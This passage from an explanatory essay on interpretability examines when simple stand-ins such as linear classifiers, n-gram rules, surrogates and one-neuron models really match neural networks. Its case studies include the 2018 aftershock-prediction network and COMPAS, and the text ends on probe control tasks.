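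The XOR network from the introduction computes h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the −2 is changed to −1, the network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is OR, and it gives the same answer as the linear model to every input. But it still contains h₂, a unit that is active only at (1,1), and setting that unit to zero raises the output there from 1 to 2. The linear model has no such unit. A researcher who reported an AND detector in this network would be right, and the linear model's agreement with the network would not be evidence against the report.

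Whether outputs are equal also depends on which inputs we check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes empirical fidelity (agreement on a finite set of points) from functional equivalence (agreement everywhere in the domain of interest). We can check the whole domain when the input is two binary values, but only a sample of it when the inputs are photographs or sentences.

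### Early training resembles a linear classifier

There is some reason to expect networks to be simple. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. With F for the network's answer, L for the linear classifier's answer and Y for the label, their measure is

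μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

I(F; Y) is the mutual information between the network's answer and the label. I(F; Y | L) is the information the network's answer adds about the label once the linear classifier's answer is known. If this second quantity is zero, μ equals I(F; Y), and the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

The table gives μ as a share of I(F; Y) when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. The last column replaces the linear classifier with a random one of equal accuracy, which outputs the correct label on some cases and a random label on the rest.

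| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data with a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The comparison with a random classifier is necessary because some agreement is expected by chance, which error consistency also corrects for. The linear classifier does much better than the random one on all four tasks, so the networks' early progress did resemble a linear model's. On the task with the first and last five classes, the linear classifier had an advantage because Nakkiran and colleagues fitted it to the network's own predictions.

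They conclude that a linear classifier explains almost all of the early improvement. This is slightly overstated, since a fifth to a quarter of the networks' information about the labels was still unexplained at this point. With more training, an 18-layer network passed 90% accuracy on the first-or-last-five task, where the best linear classifier gets 58%. Meanwhile, μ levelled off instead of falling, so the networks kept what they had in common with the linear classifier and added to it.

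Nakkiran and colleagues avoid claiming that the early network is linear. In one demonstration, they trained a network on points almost along a line, labelled by a linear rule with 10% of the labels wrong. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier still predicted the network's answers well on the data, but the boundary between the network's two answers was strongly curved in regions away from the training data.

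These results are most relevant to tasks where the network never outperforms the linear classifier. On those tasks, training may have ended while the network still resembled a linear model. But the network may also have kept changing its answers without improving them, for example by fitting wrong labels, so someone would have to check which happened.

### Simple statistics first

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed a related idea, the distributional simplicity bias, which describes the data that networks use rather than the functions they learn. According to this idea, networks first use the averages of their inputs, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated patterns.

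In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested in two ways whether a network relies only on the averages and covariances of each class. First, they edited images of one class, changing each as little as possible, so that their averages and covariances matched those of another class. A network that relied only on these statistics would assign the edited images to the other class. Second, they generated images that had a class's averages and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. Such a network would classify these as accurately as real images.

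Both effects appeared early in training and then faded. On CIFAR-10, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training the figure was much lower, in many cases below 10%. The effect hardly faded on MNIST, probably because averages and covariances are enough to generate recognizable digits.

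They found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models became better at predicting artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) or of adjacent pairs, then became worse. Most later improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

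A network restricted to simple statistics, such as averages and covariances, could still solve XOR, which no linear model can. The two classes in XOR have the same average input, but the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is −¼ in one class and +¼ in the other. The effects in these experiments also fade, which is evidence that most fully trained networks use more than simple statistics.

### N-gram rules for language models

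An n-gram rule predicts the next token by looking up what followed the same few tokens in the training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such rules agree with a Transformer. The main model had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories. A rule could use up to seven previous tokens and could keep each one, skip it, or treat it as a wildcard that matches any token, which gives 378 distinct rules.

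For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same top choice.

| Rules available | Same top choice as the model |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule (use the longest recent context found in the training data) | 56.7% |
| Best rule that uses an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6% |
| Best rule that may also skip tokens | 71.1% |
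| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 78.0% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%, and the corresponding result for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68%. The agreement is high, considering that the TinyStories model predicts the actual next token 69.6% of the time.

Only the 56.7% figure comes from a rule that someone could have written down in advance. The other figures depend on choosing a rule after seeing the model's answer, and a larger set of rules makes a fit more likely. Nguyen also makes this distinction, and calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because an explanation would have to predict when each rule applies. If the model does switch between rules, the switching is an important part of what it computes, and the n-gram account leaves it out.

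Later in training, the model's predictions moved away from the simplest rules, which use four tokens or fewer, but kept approaching rules that use six or seven. Nguyen does not think that n-grams describe leading language models, which can write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Beren Millidge, in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, listed many reasons to think that networks are mostly linear inside. Image generators have directions in their activations that correspond to features such as wearing sunglasses, and moving along one adds the feature to the picture. Linear probes recover a lot of information from activations, and erasing a linear subspace often removes a concept. Averaging the weights of separate models can also produce a working model. Millidge called the argument speculative and, in the discussion below it, gave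 a "completely uncalibrated" figure of 90% for how linear the representations are.

To see what such evidence supports, we need to separate three properties:

- The network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs.
- Near any one input, the output changes like a weighted sum.
- The network stores concepts as directions, so that a weighted sum of its activations gives the strength of a concept.

The XOR network has the last two properties but not the first. Like every ReLU network, it is exactly linear between its kinks. Its output is 0.4 at both (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), but raising x₁ increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second. Accurate local explanations at these two points would therefore give x₁ opposite effects.

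The network also stores XOR as a direction. Its hidden activations (h₁, h₂) are (0,0) for the input (0,0), (1,0) for the two inputs with a single 1, and (2,1) for (1,1), so the weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ equals XOR exactly. A concept can therefore be perfectly linear in the activations even when no linear function of the inputs can compute it. This is normal in deep classifiers, since their last layer is a linear model. Evidence that concepts are directions shows that a network has put information into a form a linear model can use, but the computation that produced that form may have been highly nonlinear.

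Millidge agrees, and wrote in the comments that the mapping from input to output is clearly nonlinear. The exchange that led to this is useful, because one commenter had called the evidence a non sequitur and proposed a direct test, which was to add two inputs and see whether the outputs add too. Allowing for a constant term, a linear function must satisfy

f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) + f(0) = 0

For the XOR network with x = (1,0) and y = (0,1), the left side is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so the network fails the test. The test is harder to apply to photographs because, as another commenter pointed out, the sum of two photographs usually looks like two transparent images laid over each other, and the network wasn't trained on images like that.

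Other objections concern the claim about concepts. One commenter cited work on erasing concepts from activations, which found that the encodings have nonlinear parts. Another suspected that researchers find linear structure because linear algebra is the tool they know best. Millidge's post raises the same worry as a way its claim could be wrong, since our methods may detect only linear features and miss everything else. The evidence from averaged models is even less directly relevant to the claim, because it concerns how outputs depend on the weights, and a function can be linear in its weights but very nonlinear in its inputs.

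### Measuring linearity with a surrogate

*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests more directly whether a network's outputs are linear by fitting a linear surrogate to them. The linearity score, λ, is the surrogate's R² against the network, or the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A λ of 1 means the network is linear on the data, while a λ near 0 means the surrogate does about as well as always predicting the average output.

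The table compares three models by their R² against the true values and gives λ in the last column. The artificial data follow the curve y = x sin x with added noise.

| Dataset | Linear model trained on true values | Network | Linear surrogate | Linearity score λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
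| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

On insurance costs, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but none of the network's advantage over a linear model. Eshbaugh concludes that the small nonlinear part is what makes the network more accurate. (The text of the paper gives this surrogate an R² of 0.666 and says it does worse than the direct linear model. Both results tables give 0.78, and 0.666 is the linearity score for concrete, so this is probably a copying error.)

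The surrogate could hardly have kept the network's advantage, since no linear model can beat the best linear model. In fact, when a network predicts as well as the inputs allow, λ follows from the other scores. The best linear fit to the network is then also the best linear fit to the true values, so

λ = R² of the linear model / R² of the network

For insurance, concrete and house prices, this ratio is 0.90, 0.69 and 0.73, close to the measured scores of 0.92, 0.67 and 0.70.

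The formula implies that if a linear model matches a network with the best possible R², λ must be 1 and the network is linear on the data. This doesn't follow if the network falls short of the best possible R². Suppose a linear effect accounts for 60% of the variance in the labels, a nonlinear effect for 10% and noise for 30%. The best linear model has an R² of 0.60. A network that learns both effects, but adds unrelated errors with a variance equal to 10% of the label variance, also has an R² of 0.60. The variance of its outputs is 80% of the label variance. Only 60 of those 80 points are linear, so λ is 0.75 and a quarter of the variance in the network's outputs is nonlinear.

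Unlike comparing accuracies, measuring λ would reveal this. But the linear model does not match the network on any of Eshbaugh's four datasets, so the study does not show what λ usually is when the two match.

### Simplified Transformers outside the training distribution

A simplified model that matches a network on inputs like the training data may differ from it on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying part of a Transformer and comparing the result with the original. They trained small two-layer Transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the next closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

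A Transformer's attention mechanism decides which earlier positions to draw information from. It compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for every earlier position, the keys. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways that interpretability researchers also use:

- keep only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most
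- sort the keys and queries into clusters and replace each one with the centre of its cluster
- give all the attention to the highest-scoring position, instead of spreading it out

On familiar bracket structures, a simplified version of the network that kept only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Simplifying the network by clustering had the same problem. On sequences nested more than 10 deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only these simplified versions would have underestimated what the network could do.

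A researcher who relied on the version that attends to a single position would instead have overestimated the network. That version was faithful to the original on new structures but slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, and both tests were outside the training distribution.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the simplified keys and queries preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. This was enough for familiar sequences, but the original network needed finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones.

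The results for computer code were similar but less uniform. Four-layer Transformers trained on Java functions agreed with their simplified versions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement did not drop on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket. The gaps between Java and the other languages were largest for predictions that require exact copying. Simplifying one attention component that helps repeat earlier words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other languages.

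Friedman and colleagues simplified the internals of small networks, one component at a time, and did not fit linear surrogates. But the problem they found applies to any stand-in fitted and checked on the same kind of data.

### Recent work on the fidelity of stand-ins

Even on familiar data, an average can hide where a surrogate fails. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) studied local surrogates, simple models meant to explain a network's behaviour near one input. The network in the study separated two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 inputs where the network scored the two classes almost equally. For each input, he fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs at random points nearby.

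The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the input, so the surrogates were least faithful where they were supposed to explain the network. With the spread that Burger used, only about 4% of the random points fall in the inner region, so errors there barely affect the average. Burger also proposes comparing the surrogate with a reference predictor:

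skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the network) / (reference's disagreement with the network)

Relative to a constant guess, the average skill was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the input.

In another experiment, on census records, changing how the random points were drawn changed the surrogates' weights without a comparable change in their fidelity. Two surrogates can therefore match a network about equally well but lead to different explanations of its answer. Common ways of drawing the points also produced impossible records, such as ones with negative capital gains, in about 73% of cases. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was defined, what share of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where local and global surrogates differ.

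*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of stand-in. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of many commercial language models, so they study open models and hope the findings carry over. The researchers gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they compared how strongly each model favoured one answer and how much deleting each sentence changed that preference. The table gives the median squared correlation between models.

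| Questions included | Agreement on the answer | Agreement on each sentence's effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Over all questions, models agreed more on answers than on the reasons for them, but much of the agreement on answers arose because both models were usually correct. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap between the two kinds of agreement almost disappears. The correlations in the last two rows are lower partly because the scores cover a narrower range.

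Deleting single words instead of sentences was a harder test of shared reasons, and agreement on their effects was only 0.17.

Similar internals did not guarantee a faithful proxy. The open models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but the patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists proxy fidelity among the field's open problems.

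### What would justify the claim

To show that a network computes a linear rule on ordinary data, a researcher needs to compare the network's outputs with the rule's, rather than compare their scores. This means fitting the rule to the network's outputs on one set of cases, fixing it, and measuring agreement on another set, separately for each correct label. As with error consistency, a retrained copy of the network provides a standard for comparison, without which a λ of 0.92 is hard to judge.

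Supporting a claim about the network in general also requires testing it on inputs where the linear rule and competing rules give different answers. In the opening example, the only such input is (1,1). For the bracket models, they were inputs with new structures or deeper nesting. A few hundred such cases may provide more evidence than a very large ordinary test set.

To show that the network follows the rule's procedure, a researcher has to intervene on its internals. This means saying in advance which parts carry out which step, changing those parts, and checking that the output changes as predicted. If the proposed procedure is a plain weighted sum, the modified network that computes OR would fail this test, because removing h₂ changes its output at (1,1).

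Few of the matches described so far have this kind of evidence, though Brendel and Bethge's tests with covered and scrambled images are a partial exception. Wu and colleagues showed only that SGC and the GCN have similar accuracy. The next step would be to fit SGC to the outputs of a trained GCN, compare their predictions on every test paper, and repeat the comparison after rewiring some of the citations.

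## The aftershock study and claims about the world read from a network

In 2018, researchers at Harvard and Google compared a network's outputs with simple formulas and found close agreement. They went further than most of the studies described so far by using that agreement to support a claim about earthquakes. Two other seismologists then showed that a two-parameter model predicted the same earthquakes as well as the network did.

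### The network and its forecasts

A large earthquake, or mainshock, changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and smaller earthquakes called aftershocks follow. Seismologists have reliable empirical laws for how quickly aftershocks become less frequent and how large the biggest will be, but find their locations harder to forecast. The best-known method uses the Coulomb failure stress change, which adds the change in stress along a fault to a fraction of the change in the stress that clamps the fault shut or pulls it open. Calculating it requires assuming how nearby faults are oriented.

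In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network that didn't need this assumption. They divided the rock around 118 mainshocks, out to 100 km from the rupture and down to 50 km deep, into cells 5 km wide. The network predicted which cells would contain an aftershock within a year. Its 12 inputs were the absolute values of the six numbers that describe the stress change in a cell, and the negatives of those absolute values. It had six hidden layers of 50 units each, with 13,451 weights and biases in total. They reserved about a quarter of the mainshocks for testing.

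The network's AUC on the test set was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress. Its forecasts were still imprecise, since only 6% of the cells it flagged contained aftershocks, compared with 3% for Coulomb stress.

DeVries and colleagues then looked for a physical interpretation. They compared the network's forecast for an idealized earthquake with 40 simple quantities, and found three that each explained more than 98% of its variance:

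- the maximum change in shear stress
- the von Mises yield criterion, a single measure of how strongly the stress change distorts the rock
- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components

They called this a "machine-learning-driven insight" that identified quantities that may control how earthquakes trigger others.

### One neuron

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a logistic regression on the logarithm of one stress quantity, a model with one weight and one bias. Its AUC was 0.85 with any of the three quantities. A second logistic regression used no stress quantities, only a cell's distance from the rupture and the average slip (how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other), and had an AUC of 0.86.

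The table compares these results with those of DeVries and colleagues. The last column comes from a check in which they left out cells more than 5 km below the deepest part of each rupture and retrained the network.

| Forecast | Fitted parameters | AUC | AUC without the deepest cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0 | 0.583 | 0.580 |
| Maximum change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 | 0.838 |
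| Von Mises criterion | 0 | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Six-layer network | 13,451 | 0.849 | 0.833 |
| Logistic regression on one stress quantity | 2 | 0.85 | – |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 | – |

Two of the single stress quantities matched the network in the original paper, before anyone fitted a logistic regression. Fitting one could not have raised their AUC, because a logistic regression on one feature either keeps or reverses that feature's ranking of the cells. In the check without the deepest cells, both quantities did slightly better than the network. The network did better than both in 18 of 20 further checks that used only one slip estimate per earthquake, so it may have a small real advantage over them.

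The sum of absolute values is a particularly direct comparison because it adds six of the network's own inputs. This linear score ranks the cells about as well as the six-layer network does.

Part of the result was also already known. In November 2017, nine months before the network paper, Meade, DeVries and colleagues ranked 38 stress quantities by how well they matched aftershock locations (*What Is Better Than Coulomb Failure Stress?*). Maximum shear stress and the second and third invariants of the stress tensor ranked highest, beating random assignment for over 80% of the slip estimates, compared with 51–64% for Coulomb stress. According to Mignan and Broccardo, the 2017 work had already reached an AUC of about 0.85. The sum of absolute values seems to have been new, since DeVries and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed it before.

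### The distance and slip formula

With r for the distance from the rupture and d for the average slip, both in metres, Mignan and Broccardo's second model is a logistic regression with the score

z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

The model is linear in the logarithms of distance and slip. Its coefficients are easier to understand as effects on the odds, the probability of an aftershock divided by the probability of none, which equal e^z. A tenfold increase in distance lowers z by 2.32, which divides the odds by about 10. A tenfold increase in slip raises z by 1.16, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2, close to the square root of 10. To a good approximation, then,

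odds ∝ √d / r

Doubling the distance halves the odds, and quadrupling the slip doubles them. All the cells around one earthquake share the same average slip, so the model ranks them by distance alone, and slip only helps when comparing cells from different earthquakes.

For an earthquake with 1 m of slip, the formula gives an aftershock probability of 0.71 for a cell at 10 km and 0.33 at 50 km. These figures are far too high for real cells because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. In the full training set, only 1.8% of cells had any. Correcting for this lowers the probabilities to about 4% and 1%.

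Seismologists already knew that the probability of an aftershock falls with distance, roughly as a power law, and Mignan and Broccardo relate the formula to this in a later survey, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*. They call the effect of distance "attenuation" and the effect of slip "productivity".

### Meade's reply

*Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Meade (2019), the senior researcher on the original study. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, Meade answered that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper".

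The data scientist Rajiv Shah had earlier complained of data leakage, partly because the network scored higher on the test data than on the training data. DeVries and Meade replied in a letter to *Nature* that they were earthquake scientists whose goal was to "gain some insight into aftershock location patterns", and that they had achieved it. *Nature* declined to issue a correction. Mignan told Synced that the network was badly overfitted, but overfitting normally gives a higher score on the training data, the opposite of what Shah reported.

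Meade and his critics agree that a simple quantity predicts as well as the network. But Meade treats that quantity as something the team extracted from the network, while Mignan and Broccardo treat it as the baseline the network should have beaten. The 2017 ranking supports Mignan and Broccardo's view, because the team had found most of the answer without a network. The abstract of the network paper also compares the network's AUC only with that of Coulomb stress, and the much closer scores of the single quantities appear in a figure.

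### What the 98% figure shows about the network

The 98% figure measures how closely a simple quantity reproduces the network's outputs, so it is evidence about the function the network computes. But DeVries and colleagues measured it on two artificial earthquakes. In the first, a 60-km fault slipped sideways by exactly 1 m along its whole length. In the second, one side of the fault moved up over the other. They also averaged the forecasts over the fault's compass direction.

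Averaging over directions may have made the network look simpler than it is. The six stress components depend on the choice of axes, even after taking absolute values, so the network's forecast can change if the same earthquake is rotated, even though the physics doesn't. The averaging hides any such change. Comparing the network's outputs with each quantity cell by cell on the real test earthquakes would be a better test of agreement.

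Even on the artificial earthquakes, the figure can't show which quantity the network uses. If two quantities each explain at least 98% of the variance in the same forecast, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the three quantities are nearly interchangeable in these cases. The network might compute one of them, a mixture, or something else that falls off similarly around the fault.

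Because the network received only absolute values and their negatives, it also could not distinguish a stress change from its exact opposite, even though Coulomb stress rises in one case and falls in the other. Mignan and Broccardo argue that losing the signs inevitably produces forecasts that look much the same in all directions. DeVries and colleagues had noted that the network's forecast was inconsistent with well-defined "stress shadows", areas beside a fault where Coulomb theory predicts few aftershocks. This inconsistency is weak evidence against stress shadows, since the network had no direct way to recognize a drop in Coulomb stress.

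### What the simple model removes from the claim about earthquakes

The network predicts aftershocks well and its predictions closely follow certain stress quantities, which is the basis for claiming that those quantities may control where aftershocks happen. But shear stress alone predicts about as well as the network, with an AUC of 0.847, so the network adds almost nothing to the evidence that shear stress matters.

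The model based on distance and slip raises a more serious problem, because it casts doubt on whether stress itself matters for the predictions. Stress changes are largest near the rupture and fade with distance, so any measure of their overall size will be high where aftershocks are common. If distance and slip predict aftershocks at least as well, the AUC does not show that stress adds information beyond which cells are close to the rupture. The test may also be too easy to reveal a difference, because it includes many cells far from the rupture, and ranking them below the near ones raises a model's AUC.

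Coulomb stress still performed badly in this test, and that finding doesn't depend on the network. But the poor result may come from how the team calculated the stress. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, speculates that Coulomb stress would also reach about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the mainshock had released all the existing stress in the region.

The match also does not show that stress is irrelevant. In *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020) used 289 slip estimates to test how well the methods predicted the number of aftershocks, not just whether a cell had any. On that harder task, simple stress quantities beat both Coulomb stress and the distance and slip model. This is better evidence for stress than the original AUC because distance did not do equally well. They also tried more realistic Coulomb calculations.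 Sharma (2023), in *Integrated Approaches to Earthquake Forecasting*, reports that allowing for differently oriented faults improved the forecasts significantly but did not change the ranking of the stress quantities.

### Using a network only to suggest hypotheses

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, defends the aftershock study by separating discovery from justification. A scientist may get a hypothesis from anywhere, including a network nobody understands, as long as the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. On this view it doesn't matter whether the network represents shear stress internally, because the revised theory must be justified by its predictions and its fit with known physics.

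In Duede's other example, a network helped mathematicians find a theorem about knots. They suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that comes from its algebra. A network predicted the signature from geometric measurements with 78% accuracy, against 25% for chance, and an analysis of its inputs singled out three of the measurements. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the corrected version. Their proof would still hold if a linear model had predicted the signature equally well, though there would then be less reason to credit the network.

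The aftershock study fits this defence less well. Duede writes that geophysicists had not considered the three quantities relevant before the network drew attention to them. The 2017 ranking contradicts this, and so does the network paper, which says earlier studies had successfully used shear stress changes and stress invariants. At most, the network drew attention to the sum of absolute values, which is nearly interchangeable with the other two in the artificial cases. The hypothesis also had no equivalent of a proof, since the independent evidence for it was another set of predictive scores that a simpler model could match too.

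### Rudin's argument and COMPAS

If a simple formula predicts as well as a network, we can use the formula and stop trying to explain the network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should design models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is doubtful that any high-stakes decision requires an opaque one.

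The aftershock study illustrates one reason for this view. An explanation of a network is a second, simpler model. It could have made the prediction itself wherever it agrees with the network, and it explains the network wrongly everywhere else. A formula like Mignan and Broccardo's is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot disagree with the model.

The best-known example with high stakes is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS turns answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail, into a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported that a linear classifier with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS. They also found that people recruited online, with no special expertise,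 did about as well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* largely replicated the result for people. Its participants were 64% accurate, COMPAS was 65% accurate, and a new logistic regression was 68% accurate.

All these scores are low. In a widely used version of the COMPAS data, 48% of 7,214 people reoffended within two years, so always predicting "no" would be right 52% of the time. The simple models may score close to the best possible because reoffending is hard to predict, or every model may lack useful information.

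*Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether it is itself a linear regression. It therefore isn't a known example of a deep network that a linear model has matched. Matching its accuracy with only age and previous convictions weakens the case for asking 137 questions to reach that accuracy, but doesn't show that COMPAS relies on those two features, because equally accurate models can give different outputs.

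### Many accurate models with different contents

The statistician Leo Breiman described the general problem in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If a researcher wants a linear model that uses five of 30 possible features, there are 142,506 ways to choose them. Many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well, but each would suggest a different set of important features.

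Semenova and Rudin later studied the whole set of such models. For a family of models F, a loss L (a measure of error) and a best model f*, the Rashomon set is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where ε is the extra loss we are willing to accept, much like the margin for a match. They argue that when this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model. This gives Rudin's recommendation some theoretical support, since it suggests when a search for an interpretable model should succeed.

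The accuracy of a single model is limited evidence about the world when different models predict about as well. In the aftershock study, if we use AUC instead of loss and group together all models within 0.02 of the best, the group includes the network, the three stress quantities and the distance and slip formula. They all forecast more aftershocks near the rupture, but they differ in whether they use stress and which kind, so the accuracy of any one of them can't establish whether stress matters or which kind does.

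Researchers can examine many members of the set instead of choosing one. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* did this with the COMPAS data. It generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from six yes-or-no variables and examined how important each variable was across them, with particular attention to race. One accurate model that gives race a small weight can't show that race is unimportant if other models with nearly the same accuracy rely on it heavily.

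### Lipton's objection

All 350 of those models are linear, so choosing a linear model doesn't solve the problem. Lipton objects to the assumption that linear models are automatically interpretable, and separates three things people might mean by a transparent model:

- a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time
- every input and weight has an intuitive meaning
- the training method is well understood, for example because it always reaches the same solution

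Linear models have a clear advantage only on the third, since they can lose the other two when they have too many inputs or heavily engineered ones. Lipton also notes that linear models often need engineered features to perform as well as deep ones. He cites his own work on hospital records, where linear models approached a recurrent network's performance only with features that were hard to interpret.

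Correlated features cause trouble even in a very small linear model. Suppose x₁ has a variance of 1, and x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome is x₁ plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. Three linear models then predict almost equally well:

| Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 49.5% |
| 2 | −1 | 49.5% |

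x₂ appears to have no effect, a positive effect or a negative effect, depending on the model. Unlike in Lipton's flu example, the models all use the same features, and their explained variance differs by only half a percentage point.

The logistic regression on one stress quantity avoids this because it has only one weight, but its input is heavily engineered. Someone has to estimate how the fault slipped, assume how stiff the rock is, and then calculate the stress. The distance and slip formula has more intuitive inputs, which Mignan and Broccardo give as a reason to prefer it. But larger earthquakes tend to have more slip, longer ruptures and greater energy release. The weight of 1.16 may reflect any of these, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if slip alone increased.

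Distance is also a stand-in for whatever physically triggers aftershocks. Felzer and Brodsky argued in 2006 that the way aftershocks thin out with distance suggests that passing seismic waves trigger them, and Richards-Dinger, Stein and Toda disputed this in 2010. The main alternative is the permanent stress change left by the mainshock. Both effects weaken with distance, so we can't tell from a weight of −2.32 on the logarithm of distance which one is responsible.

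## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested against simple baselines

Claims about a network's internals depend on the analysis method as well as the network, so the method needs its own baselines. Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two of the most common methods, and researchers can check a result from either in two ways.

One check is a simple competitor, an easier method for the same job. If word counts identify angry reviews as accurately as a probe on a language model, the probe isn't needed for that task. The other check is a null baseline, which runs the same analysis on a system known to lack the claimed structure, such as a network with random weights. If a probe detects anger equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

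A method can pass one check and fail the other. It may describe a network correctly but be useless for practical tasks, or it may outperform every other method on a task and still find convincing "concepts" in a random network.

### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a small model that predicts a label from them. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label in a form the probe can use. But the probe may have learned much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

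They proposed measuring this with a control task. The real task in their main example is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label, and its accuracy shows how much it can memorize. They define

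selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with a rank-10 weight table | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

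The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorize random labels almost as well as it learns real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12 points.

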